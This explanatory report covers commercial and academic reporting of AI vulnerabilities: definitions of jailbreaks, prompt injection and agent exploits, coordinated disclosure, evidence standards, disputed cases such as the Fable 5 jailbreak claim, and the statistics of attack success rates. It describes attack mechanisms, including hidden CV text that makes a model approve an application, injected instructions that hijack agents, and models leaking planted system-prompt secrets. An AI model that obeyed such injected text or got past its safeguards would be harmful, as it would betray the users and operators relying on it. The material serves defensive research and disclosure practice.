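# Evidence and incentives in commercial reports of AI vulnerabilities

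## What counts as an AI vulnerability report, and who writes them

An AI vulnerability report describes a way to make an AI system do something that its developer, operator or user did not permit. The system may be a model on its own, such as a chatbot that answers a question it should refuse, or a product built around a model, such as an assistant with access to a company's email. Some reports go privately to the developer, and others go straight to a company blog or social media. The practice comes from software security, where the people who find flaws and the vendors who must fix them have argued for more than three decades about how to describe a flaw, whom to tell and when to publish. AI reporting has borrowed most of its vocabulary and institutions from that field, but they only partly fit AI models.

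*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares twelve systems for reporting AI problems. Its broadest term is "flaw", which covers any conditions or behaviour that allow someone to violate a policy on safety, security or other unwanted effects. An "incident" is an event that has already caused harm, loss or a policy violation. "Hazard" and "vulnerability" both mean a set of conditions that may lead to an incident, but safety engineers use the first word and security professionals the second. A jailbreak report usually describes a vulnerability, because someone has shown that an attack could work, whether or not it has harmed anyone yet.

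### Jailbreaks, prompt injections and agent exploits

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to produce output that its safeguards are meant to block. These safeguards include training the model to refuse and, in many products, classifiers, which are separate AI systems that check requests and answers. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a briefing from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes a model that refuses a question about making a bomb but answers it when the user surrounds it with certain extra text. That text dates from the early days of ChatGPT and worked equally well on requests about hacking, weapons and prohibited sexual content. It was therefore a universal jailbreak, a single technique that unblocks a wide range of harmful requests. Other jailbreaks work on only one request or a few.

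Universality describes the range of requests an attack works for, so a universal attack can work for every forbidden topic on one model and fail on all other models. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, calls an attack "transferable" if it also works on models other than the one where it was found.

Prompt injection means hiding instructions in content a model reads, so that the model follows them as if they came from its user or operator. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs. One candidate's CV contains invisible text telling the model to approve the application, and the model does. The candidate never had access to the recruiter's system. Unlike a jailbreak, which the user carries out, this attack makes the user the victim.

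NIST calls the CV case "indirect" prompt injection and keeps "direct" prompt injection for users who type instructions meant to override the application's own. Many reports drop the adjective, so a reader has to check who supplied the instructions. For example, the *Common Weakness Enumeration* page from CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, includes a "prompt injection" in a product called OpsTree REMS where the attacker is a logged-in user of the chat assistant.

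An agent exploit is an attack that makes an AI system with tools or data access take an action its user did not authorise. In October 2026 GitLab, whose software stores and manages program code, fixed such a flaw. According to GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration* listing, one user could insert content into an AI agent's instructions and so cause commands to run under other users' names. Attackers often use prompt injection to hijack the agent, but the harm comes from what the agent can do, since a hijacked model with no tools can only produce bad text.

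Ordinary software bugs in AI products are a separate category. Suppose a chatbot's website shows one customer another customer's conversations because a server skips a login check. Correcting the server's code would fix the problem, but replacing the model would not. NIST notes that AI, being software, inherits many of the weaknesses of the traditional software supply chain.

Agent exploits often combine a weakness in the model with an ordinary design decision in the software around it. MITRE's *CWE-1427*, the entry for prompt injection in a public catalogue of weakness types, cites a library that used a model to write database queries and display the results. An injected instruction made the library run the attacker's code. The attack worked because the model followed the instruction and the library was designed to execute what the model returned. A developer can change that design without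 making the model any less susceptible to prompt injection.

Whether an effect counts as a weakness can depend on the operator's policy. The flaw in OpsTree REMS, which received a formal vulnerability identifier, let a user read the system prompt (the standing instructions a developer writes for a model). Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, publishes its system prompts and does not try to stop people from extracting them.

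### What AI reporting borrowed from software security

Coordinated disclosure means telling the developer privately first and publishing after a fix or an agreed period, known as the embargo. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University, has acted as a go-between since 1988. Its *What is Vulnerability Coordination?* describes a process in which the finder informs the vendor and suggests a publication date, the two negotiate, and they publish together. If they cannot agree, full details may still be published. CERT/CC avoids the older phrase "responsible disclosure" because vendors called publication without a patch irresponsible, while finders said the same of slow repairs. The embargo makes sense because a patch is coming. *The CERT® Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* presents the process as a way to distribute and deploy patches with the least harm to society.

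A bug bounty is a programme that pays outsiders for valid reports under published rules. The rules list the products in scope, the rewards and the conduct that counts as good-faith research. Some developers add a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who test in good faith within those rules. OpenAI runs a bounty through the company Bugcrowd, and Anthropic uses a rival, HackerOne. Payment depends on whether a report is valid, which is easy to decide when an employee can follow the finder's steps and get the same result.

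CVE, or Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, is the public list that gives each software vulnerability an identifier. OpenSSF's *Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE)* explains that the list has one record per vulnerability so that people in different organisations can be sure they are discussing the same issue. A good record, such as the GitLab one, lists the affected versions and the first safe ones (19.2.8, 19.3.5 and 19.4.2), so an administrator can check the installed version and know whether to update. CIRCL's page shows 29 CVE records under MITRE's category for prompt injection, the newest from 11 November 2026.

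A CNA, or CVE Numbering Authority, is an organisation allowed to assign CVE identifiers within a stated scope. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024), the CNA whose scope fits best, often the product's supplier, has the first opportunity to assign an identifier. GitLab assigned the identifier for its own flaw, while VulnCheck, a security company, assigned the one for the flaw in OpsTree REMS. This arrangement depends on the product having an identifiable supplier and on engineers being able to tell flaws apart. The rules' main test for separating flaws is whether a supplier could fix each one independently. Deciding which AI findings qualify is harder, but a CNA may not base that decision solely on the technology being AI.

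The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of a software vulnerability from 0 to 10. Its current specification, FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023), has a Base group of metrics for qualities "constant over time and across user environments" and other groups for changing threats and local conditions. Two people who score the same flaw in different months and on different networks should therefore be able to agree on its Base metrics.

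These institutions work best when a product has a fixed version, an attack gives the same result each time, and a patch ends the problem.

### Where the software assumptions fail

Models usually generate text partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a refusal on the first attempt and a forbidden answer on the second. MITRE advises testers to run the same case several times, and to test again whenever the model or its weights change. If an attack works on one attempt in twenty, a bounty programme employee who tries it three times has an 86% chance of seeing it fail every time (0.95³, if the attempts are independent) and may close a genuine report as false. A finder can make the opposite mistake and present one lucky success as a reliable method. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) recommends that a report on model outputs state how often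 the relevant prompts produce the unwanted output, a figure that software advisories seldom need.

Version numbers are also less helpful. Most people use commercial models through a website or a programming interface, and the developer can change the model, or the classifiers around it, without telling them. Anthropic warns that the classifiers on its Claude Fable 5 model might change in response to feedback. Longpre and colleagues point out that an issue in a hosted service may no longer be reproducible once the developer has dealt with it. A sceptic who tries a published attack a month later and fails therefore can't tell whether the developer fixed the flaw or the attack never worked. The model's name isn't specific enough either, since "Claude" covers several model families, versions and modes, which people reach through Anthropic's site, its interface for programmers or other companies'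 products. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need these details to repair a flaw, but most reporting forms have a field only for the model's name, or leave the rest to free text.

One technique may also work on several developers' models. Software security has a similar problem, since many products can contain the same faulty library, and CERT/CC has long coordinated repairs among several vendors at once. A library's maintainer can issue a corrected copy, but when separately trained models are vulnerable to the same attack, each developer has to build its own defence. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) proposes coordination centres that would pass each report to every affected party. For now, Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) write in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that flaws affecting everyone reach only one company. This weakens the case for the embargo,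 because the attack may still work on a competitor's model when the first developer has finished its repairs and the finder publishes.

The biggest difference is that prompt injection may never be fully fixable. David C compares it with SQL injection, an attack in which text typed into a web form reaches a database as a command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending commands and data to the database separately. A language model has no such separation, because it receives one stream of text and predicts what comes next. Developers can make attacks fail more often by training the model to favour some instructions over others or by marking certain passages as data. David C thinks there is a good chance that nothing will ever stop the attacks completely, and warns buyers to beware of any product that claims to.

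CNAS argues that every model can in principle be jailbroken, because it learns from examples only an approximate boundary between what to refuse and what to answer. Hardening still makes a large difference. In January 2026 Anthropic reported that testers had spent more than 1,700 hours attacking one set of defences without finding a universal jailbreak, although they found narrower ones. Five months later the documentation for Fable 5 disclosed that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, had developed a jailbreak for that model within hours.

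How quickly developers can respond is disputed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, report Google's position that such problems need long-term work across disciplines. They disagree, because some methods let a defender block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Both positions are compatible with a fix that leaves some attacks working. Unlike most software patches, a fix can also block legitimate use. To catch more attacks on Fable 5, Anthropic widened what it calls the safety margin, and the model now refuses more harmless requests.

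Agent exploits most resemble ordinary software vulnerabilities, because a developer can take a dangerous tool away from the agent or limit what it may do with untrusted content, and those limits hold however the attacker words the instruction. GitLab could publish version numbers for its flaw, whereas the developer of a jailbroken chatbot may only be able to report that the attack succeeds less often. *Coordinated Disclosure for AI (2024)* therefore proposed a separate process and a separate list for model flaws, based on coordinated disclosure and CVE.

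### Who writes the reports

Companies that sell AI security publish findings about other firms' models and products, usually alongside something they sell. Some also help run the system that classifies those findings. An employee of the security firm Praetorian submitted MITRE's entry on prompt injection, and VulnCheck assigns CVE identifiers. Bounty platforms also have a commercial interest. In *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure*, Cohen and Sherrets argue for stronger legal protection of outside researchers, which has obvious merit but would also bring their employer business.

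AI developers publish test results for their own models, descriptions of their safeguards and, lately, proposals for grading attacks. In July 2026 Anthropic published a list of the cyber activities that Fable 5's classifiers should block and a draft severity scale for jailbreaks. Independent researchers publish demonstrations, often on social media, or send them privately to a developer. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025) describes these as the two usual ways a flaw is reported, either in a discreet email that nobody hears of again or through a public shaming. Academics publish measurements of attacks and designs for better reporting. Government institutes publish test findings, attack research and guidance. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also test models before release.

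Longpre and Appel sort evaluators by their distance from the developer: its own staff, contractors, and outsiders with no contract. They acknowledge grey areas, of which there are many. For example, Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests unreleased models for many developers, and has also published criticism of how developers treat reports. The university-led team behind *FLARE-AI* includes a Google employee.

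A claim from a well-placed source can leave much unresolved, as the Fable 5 case shows. Within days of the model's release in June 2026, US officials heard that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had jailbroken it and apparently obtained information useful for cyberattacks. The Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using the model, and Anthropic withdrew it from all public use but has since restored access. According to CNAS, Anthropic described a "potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak" for which it had seen only verbal evidence, while the administration relied on a "highly credible trusted partner". Amazon later worked with Anthropic on the severity scale.

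An outsider could not have judged the finding from either description. A usable report has to state whether the attack happened, on which model and version, and whether somebody else can reproduce it. It also has to state how often the attack works and out of how many attempts, what it gives an attacker compared with the tools and models already available, and how bad the result would be. Finally, it has to state whom the finder told and when, and who gains if readers believe the report or dismiss it.

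## Showing that a finding is real and can be repeated

A finding is real if the system did what the report describes, and repeatable if somebody else can make the system do it again under the same conditions. Hosted models change and their answers vary, so a finder has to write down the conditions during the test, since they may be impossible to recover a week later.

### The evidence record

Ten items let a second tester repeat a test, or work out why the repeat came out differently.

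| Item | What a second tester can check with it |
|---|---|
| Model and dated version | Whether both testers used the same model |
| Product surface (app, website or programming interface) | Whether the same classifiers stood between the user and the model |
| System prompt | Whether the operator's instructions forbade the behaviour, allowed it or invited it |
| Sampling settings | Whether chance could explain a different result |
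| Tools and permissions | Whether the agent could take the action, and who had given it that power |
| Account state (memory, earlier uploads, special access) | Whether the output came from the tester's own data, or needed access that other users lack |
| Date and time | Whether the developer changed something between the two tests |
| Number of attempts, including failures | How many tries to make before calling the finding false |
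| Full transcripts | Whether earlier messages supplied the answer or approved the action |
| Rule for success | Whether both testers would count the same output as a success |

It can be hard to tell which model produced an answer. When Claude Fable 5 came out, classifiers screened every prompt before it reached the model. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, Anthropic's own apps sent flagged prompts to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, which answered instead. Claude Code, the company's programming tool, recorded the switch in a separate log event, not in the answer. Flagged prompts sent through the programming interface got a refusal. A tester who saved only the conversation could therefore credit Fable 5 with an answer from Opus 4.8. A second tester who repeated the prompt through the programming interface would see a refusal and might conclude that the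 first had fabricated the result.

Testers can also fail to notice that two names refer to one model. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) tested eight models for MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks. They meant to exclude any model that had helped to write the attacks, because those attacks might work unusually well on it. But a small Qwen model wrote the prompts for one attack, and a compressed copy of it, under a slightly different name, was among the eight. The team discovered this after the tests and calculated that the overlap could not change the model's grade. For the next version, they will compare the underlying models rather than the names hosting companies give them.

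Sampling settings control how randomly a model chooses each word. *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026) examines how leak-test results depend on conditions like these. Its tests fix the model, its numerical precision and its training seed, and use greedy decoding, in which the model always produces the most likely next piece of text. Chat apps rarely let users choose such settings. A finder working through an app can only note that the settings were unavailable and compensate with more attempts.

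Failed attempts belong in the record as well as successes. OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty programme accepts reports that an outsider's text can hijack a user's agent only if the behaviour is reproducible at least 50% of the time (OpenAI, 2026). A finder who saved only one successful attempt can't show that success rate. The threshold excludes flukes, but also attacks that work one time in five, which would still be useful to a criminal who can send the same email to thousands of people.

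Full transcripts matter because they can reveal cheating that screenshots of the final answers would not show. In *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026) had an AI agent attack 363 models. They stored every request and response with a timestamp, and never counted a connection error as a success. The secret that the agent was trying to extract was in a folder it had been told not to open, so a researcher reviewed the transcripts of every session to check that the agent had not cheated.

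The definition of success can be enough to determine a test's result. Maple and colleagues could not reproduce some of the published success rates for attacks in their benchmark, partly because earlier papers defined success differently. Some counted any response that wasn't a refusal, others required a substantive attempt at an answer, and others required an answer that achieved the harmful purpose. Newer models may also resist old attacks better, and an attack tuned to one model often fails on another. Tests of agents have a similar ambiguity. Maple and colleagues cite WASP, a benchmark for web agents that separates diverting an agent from the user's task from completing what the attacker wanted. A report that counts diversions will show a higher success rate than one that counts completed attacks, even if both describe the same runs.

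### The standard flaw report

Longpre and Appel describe a standard AI Flaw Report, which they and other researchers proposed in 2025 in *In House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. It requires information on the system, which can include most of the evidence record: version, product surface, system prompt, settings and permissions. It also requires timestamps, which let a developer look for the session in its own logs.

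A careful finder then describes the flaw, keeping what happened separate from any theory about its cause. In *URGENT*, a bounty report about ChatGPT, Uzonyi (2026) put "prompt injection" in the title and later acknowledged that the available record showed no injected instructions. A developer who took the title literally would have looked for the wrong fault.

The finder then explains how to reproduce the flaw and names the policies it violates. Naming a policy can show that the developer actually permits the reported behavior, such as getting Claude to reveal its system prompt. Tags help the developer decide what to fix first, and reports on a model's outputs also include the frequency figures mentioned earlier. The form fills in some fields automatically on submission, and others are optional. Google wants some of the same information, and SecurityWeek reports that complaints about content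 generated by Google's AI products should include the model, the context and other metadata.

The finder of an agent exploit also has to prove that the agent performed an action. A model can write that it has sent an email without sending one, so a transcript alone is weak evidence. The finder needs the log of tool calls, with the inputs, result and time of each, and a copy of the page, email or document that contained the injected instructions. The finder also needs a record of the agent's permissions, the confirmations it requested, and the state of the affected file or account before and after the exploit. Evidence from outside the agent is stronger. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) accepts data theft as proven only from the log of the server that received the data, because the model cannot influence that log.

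### Invented leaks and planted secrets

Models can write convincing text about anything, including their own instructions and the computers they run on. A user who asks a chatbot for the files on its server may receive a list of files that do not exist. OpenAI's early bounty would not pay for getting a model to pretend to reveal secrets or to pretend to be a computer running code, according to the technology news site htxt.co.za.

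A genuine list can also mislead. ChatGPT's code tool is supposed to run Python inside a sandbox, an isolated environment where a user can do little damage. Willison's *OpenAI Public Bug Bounty* quotes a rule that anyone who thought they had escaped the sandbox had to include the system's description of its operating system in their report. OpenAI explained what that description looks like inside the sandbox. This check works because OpenAI can compare the description with its own machines.

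Alleged system prompts are harder to check, because the developer may never publish the original. *Just Ask* (2026) reports three checks on the prompts it extracted. It compared its Grok prompt with the one xAI had published, and the two scored 0.89 for similarity of meaning. It compared its Claude Code prompt with versions that others had recovered from the software Anthropic distributes. It also looked for the structure that production prompts usually have. The comparison with xAI's text is good evidence that Grok disclosed the substance of its instructions, but a score for meaning doesn't show that any particular sentence is accurate. The structural check is much weaker, since a model that has seen many system prompts can invent one with the usual sections. Repeating the extraction in a fresh conversation helps only somewhat, because a model can invent the same thing twice.

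A planted secret, or canary, removes most of this doubt. The tester generates a random string, puts it where the model is supposed to protect it, and checks whether it appears in the model's output. Serpa and colleagues put a 16-character string of letters and digits in each model's system prompt with an instruction never to reveal it. If each character is equally likely to be any of the 62 letters and digits, a guess has one chance in 62¹⁶, or about 5 × 10²⁸, of being right. Of the 363 models, 296 revealed the string, 50 did not reveal it, and the team discarded 17 that it could not test.

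The attacking agent must not see the secret string in advance, because it might include the string in a prompt and the model could then simply repeat it. Serpa and colleagues therefore had their software replace the string with a placeholder before showing any answer to the agent. They used the same string for all the models and printed it in their paper, so anyone who repeats the study should generate a new one in case newer models have learned the original.

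The choice of test also affects what counts as a leak. Serpa and colleagues counted only the exact string as a leak, so a model that revealed it in encoded form or with spaces between the characters would have passed. *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* uses a test that ignores punctuation and spaces and decodes one common encoding, which would catch some of those cases.

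A captured string proves that the model followed a user's request over its system instruction at least once, and Serpa and colleagues claim no more than that. A model that reveals a meaningless string might still withhold a credit card number, and the test doesn't measure whether it would explain how to build a weapon. When a model did not reveal the string, the researchers conclude only that their own attempts failed.

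Uzonyi had no canary when ChatGPT, during ordinary use, showed him what looked like another person's medical records. Reviewers closed his first report as not reproducible and asked for proof of impact. After a broader internal review, OpenAI reopened the case, said that the underlying issue "occurred only in narrow conditions", rated it critical and paid $2,000. Uzonyi writes that OpenAI confirmed the data as authentic, but on the same page he writes that it did not. The payment is good evidence that the fault was real, but the claim that a real patient's records leaked remains unproven.

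Uzonyi argues that a bounty programme should check such reports against its own records before closing them. That seems right, because repeating the prompt can't show whether the model leaked real data or invented it. A real leak may happen only once, and a model may invent similar data every time. An outsider who suspects a leak between users can at least open two test accounts, plant a canary in one and look for it in the other.

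### Useless answers, unusual settings and approved actions

A response to a jailbreak attempt can look dangerous but be useless to an attacker. *How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (2026) sorts responses into five groups: rejective, irrelevant, unhelpful, incorrect and successful. Its manual checks found that widely used judges based on GPT-4 overestimated attack success by 27% on average. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) likewise warns that each false positive counts a failed or insufficient answer as a successful attack. To control for this, someone who knows the subject can compare the answer with the original request. Maple and colleagues score separately whether a response treats the harmful act as acceptable and whether it materially helps someone to carry it out, so a response that condemns a crime and then explains how to commit it does not pass as a refusal.

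The tester should also send the plain request, without the jailbreak. If the model answers anyway, the jailbreak wasn't needed. In the MLCommons tests, models gave unsafe responses to 11.08% of plain requests and 18.65% of requests under attack. Reporting only the higher figure would attribute to the attacks failures that happen without them. Both figures depend on automated judges that tended to mark safe responses as unsafe, so the comparison is more informative than either number alone.

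Some attacks work only in a configuration no real user has, such as one with a safety filter turned off or a special developer option turned on. To rule this out, the tester repeats the attack on a new account and a fresh installation with default settings, using only the powers the supposed attacker would have. An artificial setting is legitimate if the author discloses it. Serpa and colleagues wrote their own system prompt and gave the models no tools, and they state that their results do not predict how a model would behave in another deployment.

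An agent that seems to have followed injected instructions may have done only what its user approved. Researchers can check this with a log of every permission request and the user's response. The scope of each approval matters, because a user who lets an agent read a folder has not agreed to let it email the contents to a stranger. Researchers can also run the same task with harmless text in place of the injected instructions. If the agent still takes the action, the instructions did not cause it.

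### The public claim to have jailbroken Claude Fable 5

A case in June 2026 involved several of these problems. Shortly after Fable 5 launched, a well-known jailbreaker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed on X to have "liberated" the model. This claim was separate from the Amazon report that reached US officials. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* describes the evidence as several screenshots and an alleged copy of the model's system prompt. Pliny said the method had produced useful information on cybersecurity, chemistry, psychological manipulation and explosives.

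Anthropic replied that the post did not demonstrate a jailbreak of Fable 5's safety systems. It examined the examples and concluded that Fable 5 had not produced some of them, and that the others contained only general information that was already public. It argued that Pliny had coaxed the model into continuing after it refused, a known weakness of nearly all language models, and that this left the separate classifiers intact. The company also reviewed recent usage and found no sign that anyone had bypassed its safeguards to get genuinely dangerous content.

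Anthropic required Fable 5 users to let it keep their prompts and outputs for 30 days. If Pliny had shared the complete transcripts and times, and Anthropic its log of which model answered each prompt, a neutral reviewer could have compared them to establish which model wrote the answers. The automatic switch to Opus 4.8 might explain the mismatch without any dishonesty. Specialists could then have compared the remaining answers with what an ordinary search finds, and published their conclusions without the answers. Outsiders currently have only Pliny's screenshots and Anthropic's internal review.

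The alleged system prompt would have added little to the evidence. VPN Central's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* notes that Anthropic had not confirmed it as authentic. Anthropic publishes its system prompts, so the alleged prompt could be checked against the official text. A match would show that Pliny had extracted the prompt, but not that the classifiers had failed.

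Part of the dispute was over what counts as a "jailbreak", which no log could settle. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic says a true jailbreak must bypass the core safeguards and give meaningful help with high-risk activities. Under the more common definition, getting forbidden output past the model's trained refusals is enough. Pliny may well have shown a jailbreak in this broader sense, but the screenshots did not establish that Fable 5 would help anyone carry out a serious attack.

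### SquareX and the Comet browser

Comet is a browser with a built-in agent, made by the AI company Perplexity. *Comet's MCP API Allows AI Browsers to Execute Local Commands*, published in November 2025 by SquareX, which sells browser security, claims that extensions built into Comet could run commands on the user's computer without explicit permission, through an interface for connecting AI applications to outside tools. Ordinary browsers block this kind of access. The same page advertises SquareX's own browser extension as a solution.

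Only pages on Perplexity's own site could reach the two extensions, and users could neither see nor disable them. SquareX argued that anyone who broke into that site, or interfered with its traffic, could take over users' machines. Its video instead showed an attack that was easier to stage, in which the researchers turned on developer mode, installed a fake extension by hand in place of one of Comet's own, and used it to run ransomware.

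Perplexity called this "fake security research". In Help Net Security's *Security gap in Perplexity’s Comet browser exposed users to system-level attacks*, a Perplexity spokesperson says the video shows a human doing what SquareX blamed on the agent. Perplexity also said that users must consent when they set up a local tool and must confirm any further commands. SquareX answered that it used the fake extension only to demonstrate the interface without attacking Perplexity, and that Comet never asked the researchers for permission. It also said the attack worked on every Comet installation on Mac and Windows without extra configuration.

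The companies also disagreed about whether SquareX had properly reported the problem. SquareX said it notified Perplexity on 4 November and had heard nothing by the time it published on 19 November. According to TechRadar's *Perplexity responds to Comet browser vulnerability claims, argues "fake news"*, Perplexity had received a link to a Google document it could not open, asked for access and got no reply. After SquareX published, Perplexity disabled the interface without announcing it. Perplexity told Help Net Security that it had acted from an "abundance of caution", because the publicity would encourage people to try new attacks.

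SquareX and Perplexity agreed that Comet could run local commands, and Perplexity described the interface as the way Comet runs local tools. They disagreed about whether Comet got the user's consent first, which a test could have settled. A neutral tester could install the version from before the update, leave every other setting alone, and record the screen and the system's log of programs while the command runs. Installing the fake extension by hand is not the same as approving the command it later triggers, so the recording would need to show whether Comet asked for approval before running it. TechRadar reports SquareX's claim that three outside researchers had replicated the attack. Their names, Comet versions and logs would have made the claim more credible.

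Repeating the demonstration in the video would not show that a remote attacker could do the same. SquareX could not lawfully break into Perplexity's site to find out, but Perplexity could have set up a test copy and let someone try. Even a successful test would not show how likely a real break-in was. SecurityWeek's *SquareX and Perplexity Quarrel Over Alleged Comet Browser Vulnerability* reports that SquareX acknowledged an attacker would first need to hijack an extension or get into Perplexity's systems. The evidence supports SquareX's claim that Comet had a powerful and poorly documented capability, but it does not show that an ordinary web page could have exploited it. Settling the argument about the report itself required only the original messages and the document's sharing history.

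### Publishing enough to check without handing over the attack

A complete record of a working jailbreak is also a set of instructions for using it. Some researchers accept this risk: Maple and colleagues note that JailbreakBench, an academic benchmark, requires open release of attack materials so that others can repeat the results. They object that publication makes misuse easier, particularly against open-weight models, which anyone can download and no developer can patch centrally. Developers can also train their models on the published prompts, which raises scores without making the models more robust.

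MLCommons therefore publishes its benchmark results in aggregate and keeps the detailed evidence for controlled review. It reports each model's overall grade and change in safety under attack, but pools the results for each type of harm and each category of attack across all the models. It also publishes its scoring rubric, its rules for what counts as a violation and the measured error rates of its automated judges. It withholds the specific attacks, the prompts, the code and the judges' exact configuration. It keeps the prompts, responses, human annotations and scores, and will show them to authorised auditors and researchers under controlled conditions. A member organisation has already reviewed how the team implemented the attacks.

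Because nobody can take back a published result, the team judged each release by the worst realistic harm it could cause. It expects never to publish anything more detailed than pooled results for weapons capable of mass casualties. Child-safety experts advised that results for each model on child sexual exploitation would help organisations that respond to such abuse, so the team expects to publish those in future, but only with margins of error. The first version could not provide these because its judges make too many mistakes and it used only 24 original requests for each type of harm.

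These rules guard against misuse, but readers still have to trust whoever has seen the evidence. Outsiders can criticise the published method but can't rerun the test, and MLCommons decides who receives access. Its benchmark paper has authors from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and NVIDIA, so an auditor unconnected to the members would be more persuasive than a member organisation. Maple and colleagues want verification to rest on retained evidence and independent review, and suggest using confidential appendices and timestamped submissions.

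A company with a single finding can use the same methods. It can publish the model version, settings, dates, number of attempts and rule for success, and share the prompts and transcripts privately with the developer and an independent reviewer. To prove later that it did not edit the evidence, it can also publish a checksum of the private file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the contents. Many agent exploits need to be kept secret for less time than jailbreak prompts, which may keep working against other companies' models. For example, a full account of SquareX's test would have given attackers little once Perplexity had disabled the interface and users had installed the update.

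## Measuring how often an attack works

An attack success rate is the share of attempts, or of goals, for which a judge decides the attack worked. A goal is something an attacker wants from the model, such as instructions for a particular crime, and an attempt is one try at getting it. The judge can be a person, a written rule or another AI model.

One verified success proves that an attack can work, so a report meant only to show that doesn't need a success rate. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) exempts tests with that purpose from its criticism of success rates. A rate matters when somebody claims that an attack works often, or that one model is safer than another.

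### What the percentage counts

Suppose a tester picks 50 goals, opens two conversations for each goal and makes five attempts in each conversation. Of the 500 attempts, 40 produce a forbidden answer. Those 40 answers come from 30 of the 100 conversations and cover 20 of the 50 goals. The first attempt succeeds for three of the 50 goals.

| What the tester counts | Calculation | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
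| First attempt at each goal | 3 of 50 | 6% |
| All attempts | 40 of 500 | 8% |
| Conversations with at least one success | 30 of 100 | 30% |
| Goals with at least one success in ten attempts | 20 of 50 | 40% |

All four percentages are correct, so a company selling protection could publish 40% and the model's developer 6% without either lying. The first-attempt rate suits an attack that gets one chance, such as an email with hidden instructions that an assistant reads once. If the attacker can keep trying until one attempt works, the rate for the best of ten attempts is more suitable.

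None of these rates shows whether the same prompt produced every success, since each of the 20 goals might have needed a different one. To show that a jailbreak is universal, a tester has to combine one unchanged prompt with every goal and report how many goals it works for.

Chouldechova and colleagues at Microsoft point out that a published "attack success rate" is usually the share of goals met, rather than the share of attacks that worked. Researchers also use the same name for different calculations. In one study they cite, "Top-1" means that at least one of several attacks met the goal, while in another it means the success rate of the single best attack across all goals. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), a report for the network equipment company Cisco, divides successes in long conversations by the number of attacks, about 4.8 per conversation. Measuring the share of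 conversations in which any attack worked would usually give a higher figure.

### Small samples

Three successes in ten attempts make a rate of 30%, but models with very different true rates could easily produce that result. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true rates that fit the data reasonably well. Wilson's formula for it works even with small samples. If p is the observed rate, n the number of attempts and z = 1.96, then:

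centre = (p + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)

half-width = z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²) / (1 + z²/n)

For three successes in ten, the interval is centred at 0.355 with a half-width of 0.248, so it runs from about 11% to 60%. A developer who repairs the model and then sees one success in ten has no good evidence that the repair helped.

Many reports use a simpler formula, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n). It is accurate enough for large samples, such as the 2,006 single prompts that Conley and Chang sent to each model. But for the results that get the most publicity, where an attack always works or never works, it gives an interval of zero width.

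An attack that fails in all 100 attempts may still have a true success rate above zero. If the rate were 3%, the chance of 100 failures in a row would be 0.97¹⁰⁰, or just under 5%. Rates much above 3% are hard to reconcile with the result, while a rate of 1% is consistent with it. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit on the rate after n attempts that all fail is about 3/n.

These formulas assume that attempts are independent, but ten attempts at the same goal are not, because a model that refuses a request once will probably refuse it again. The 500 attempts in the example therefore contain less information than 500 attempts at 500 different goals. The safest interval for that experiment counts goals instead of attempts, and 20 of 50 goals gives 28% to 54%.

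### Repeated attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. With a 2% chance per attempt, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is about 87%. An attack that looks negligible in a table of first attempts can therefore be very likely to work for an attacker who automates many attempts.

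However, attempts are rarely independent. Some forbidden requests are harder to get answered than others, and an average hides this. If a model has a 2% chance of answering any forbidden request on each try, 100 tries at each request will get answers to about 87% of them. If it always answers one request in 50 and never answers the rest, the average is also 2%, but 100 tries at each will still get answers to only 2% of them. A tester can show which case applies by publishing the number of successes for each request.

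Chouldechova and colleagues observed this effect in two versions of Meta's Llama 2. They collected 49 answers to each of 100 harmful requests under each of 49 settings. The chance of success on a single try stayed near 20% under almost all the settings. The chance of at least one success in 49 tries rose with temperature, which controls how random the model's answers are. Higher temperatures made many requests less likely to succeed, but gave others a small chance where they had practically none before, and even a small chance can produce a success over many tries.

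The attempts can also affect one another. An attacker who studies each refusal and rewrites the prompt will do better than the formula predicts. At temperature zero, resending an identical prompt mostly returns the same answer, so the hundredth try adds almost nothing. Developers may also intervene: OpenAI writes in its system card for GPT-5.5, a document on the model's tests and safeguards, that it may review accounts that reach certain thresholds for cyber risk and suspend some of them. If an attacker would lose the account after 20 attempts, a laboratory test that makes 100 on an account exempt from suspension will overstate the danger from repetition.

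### Errors by the judge

Reading thousands of answers is slow, so most testers use an automated judge. Its errors affect the observed rate in a predictable way:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + false-positive rate × (1 − true rate)

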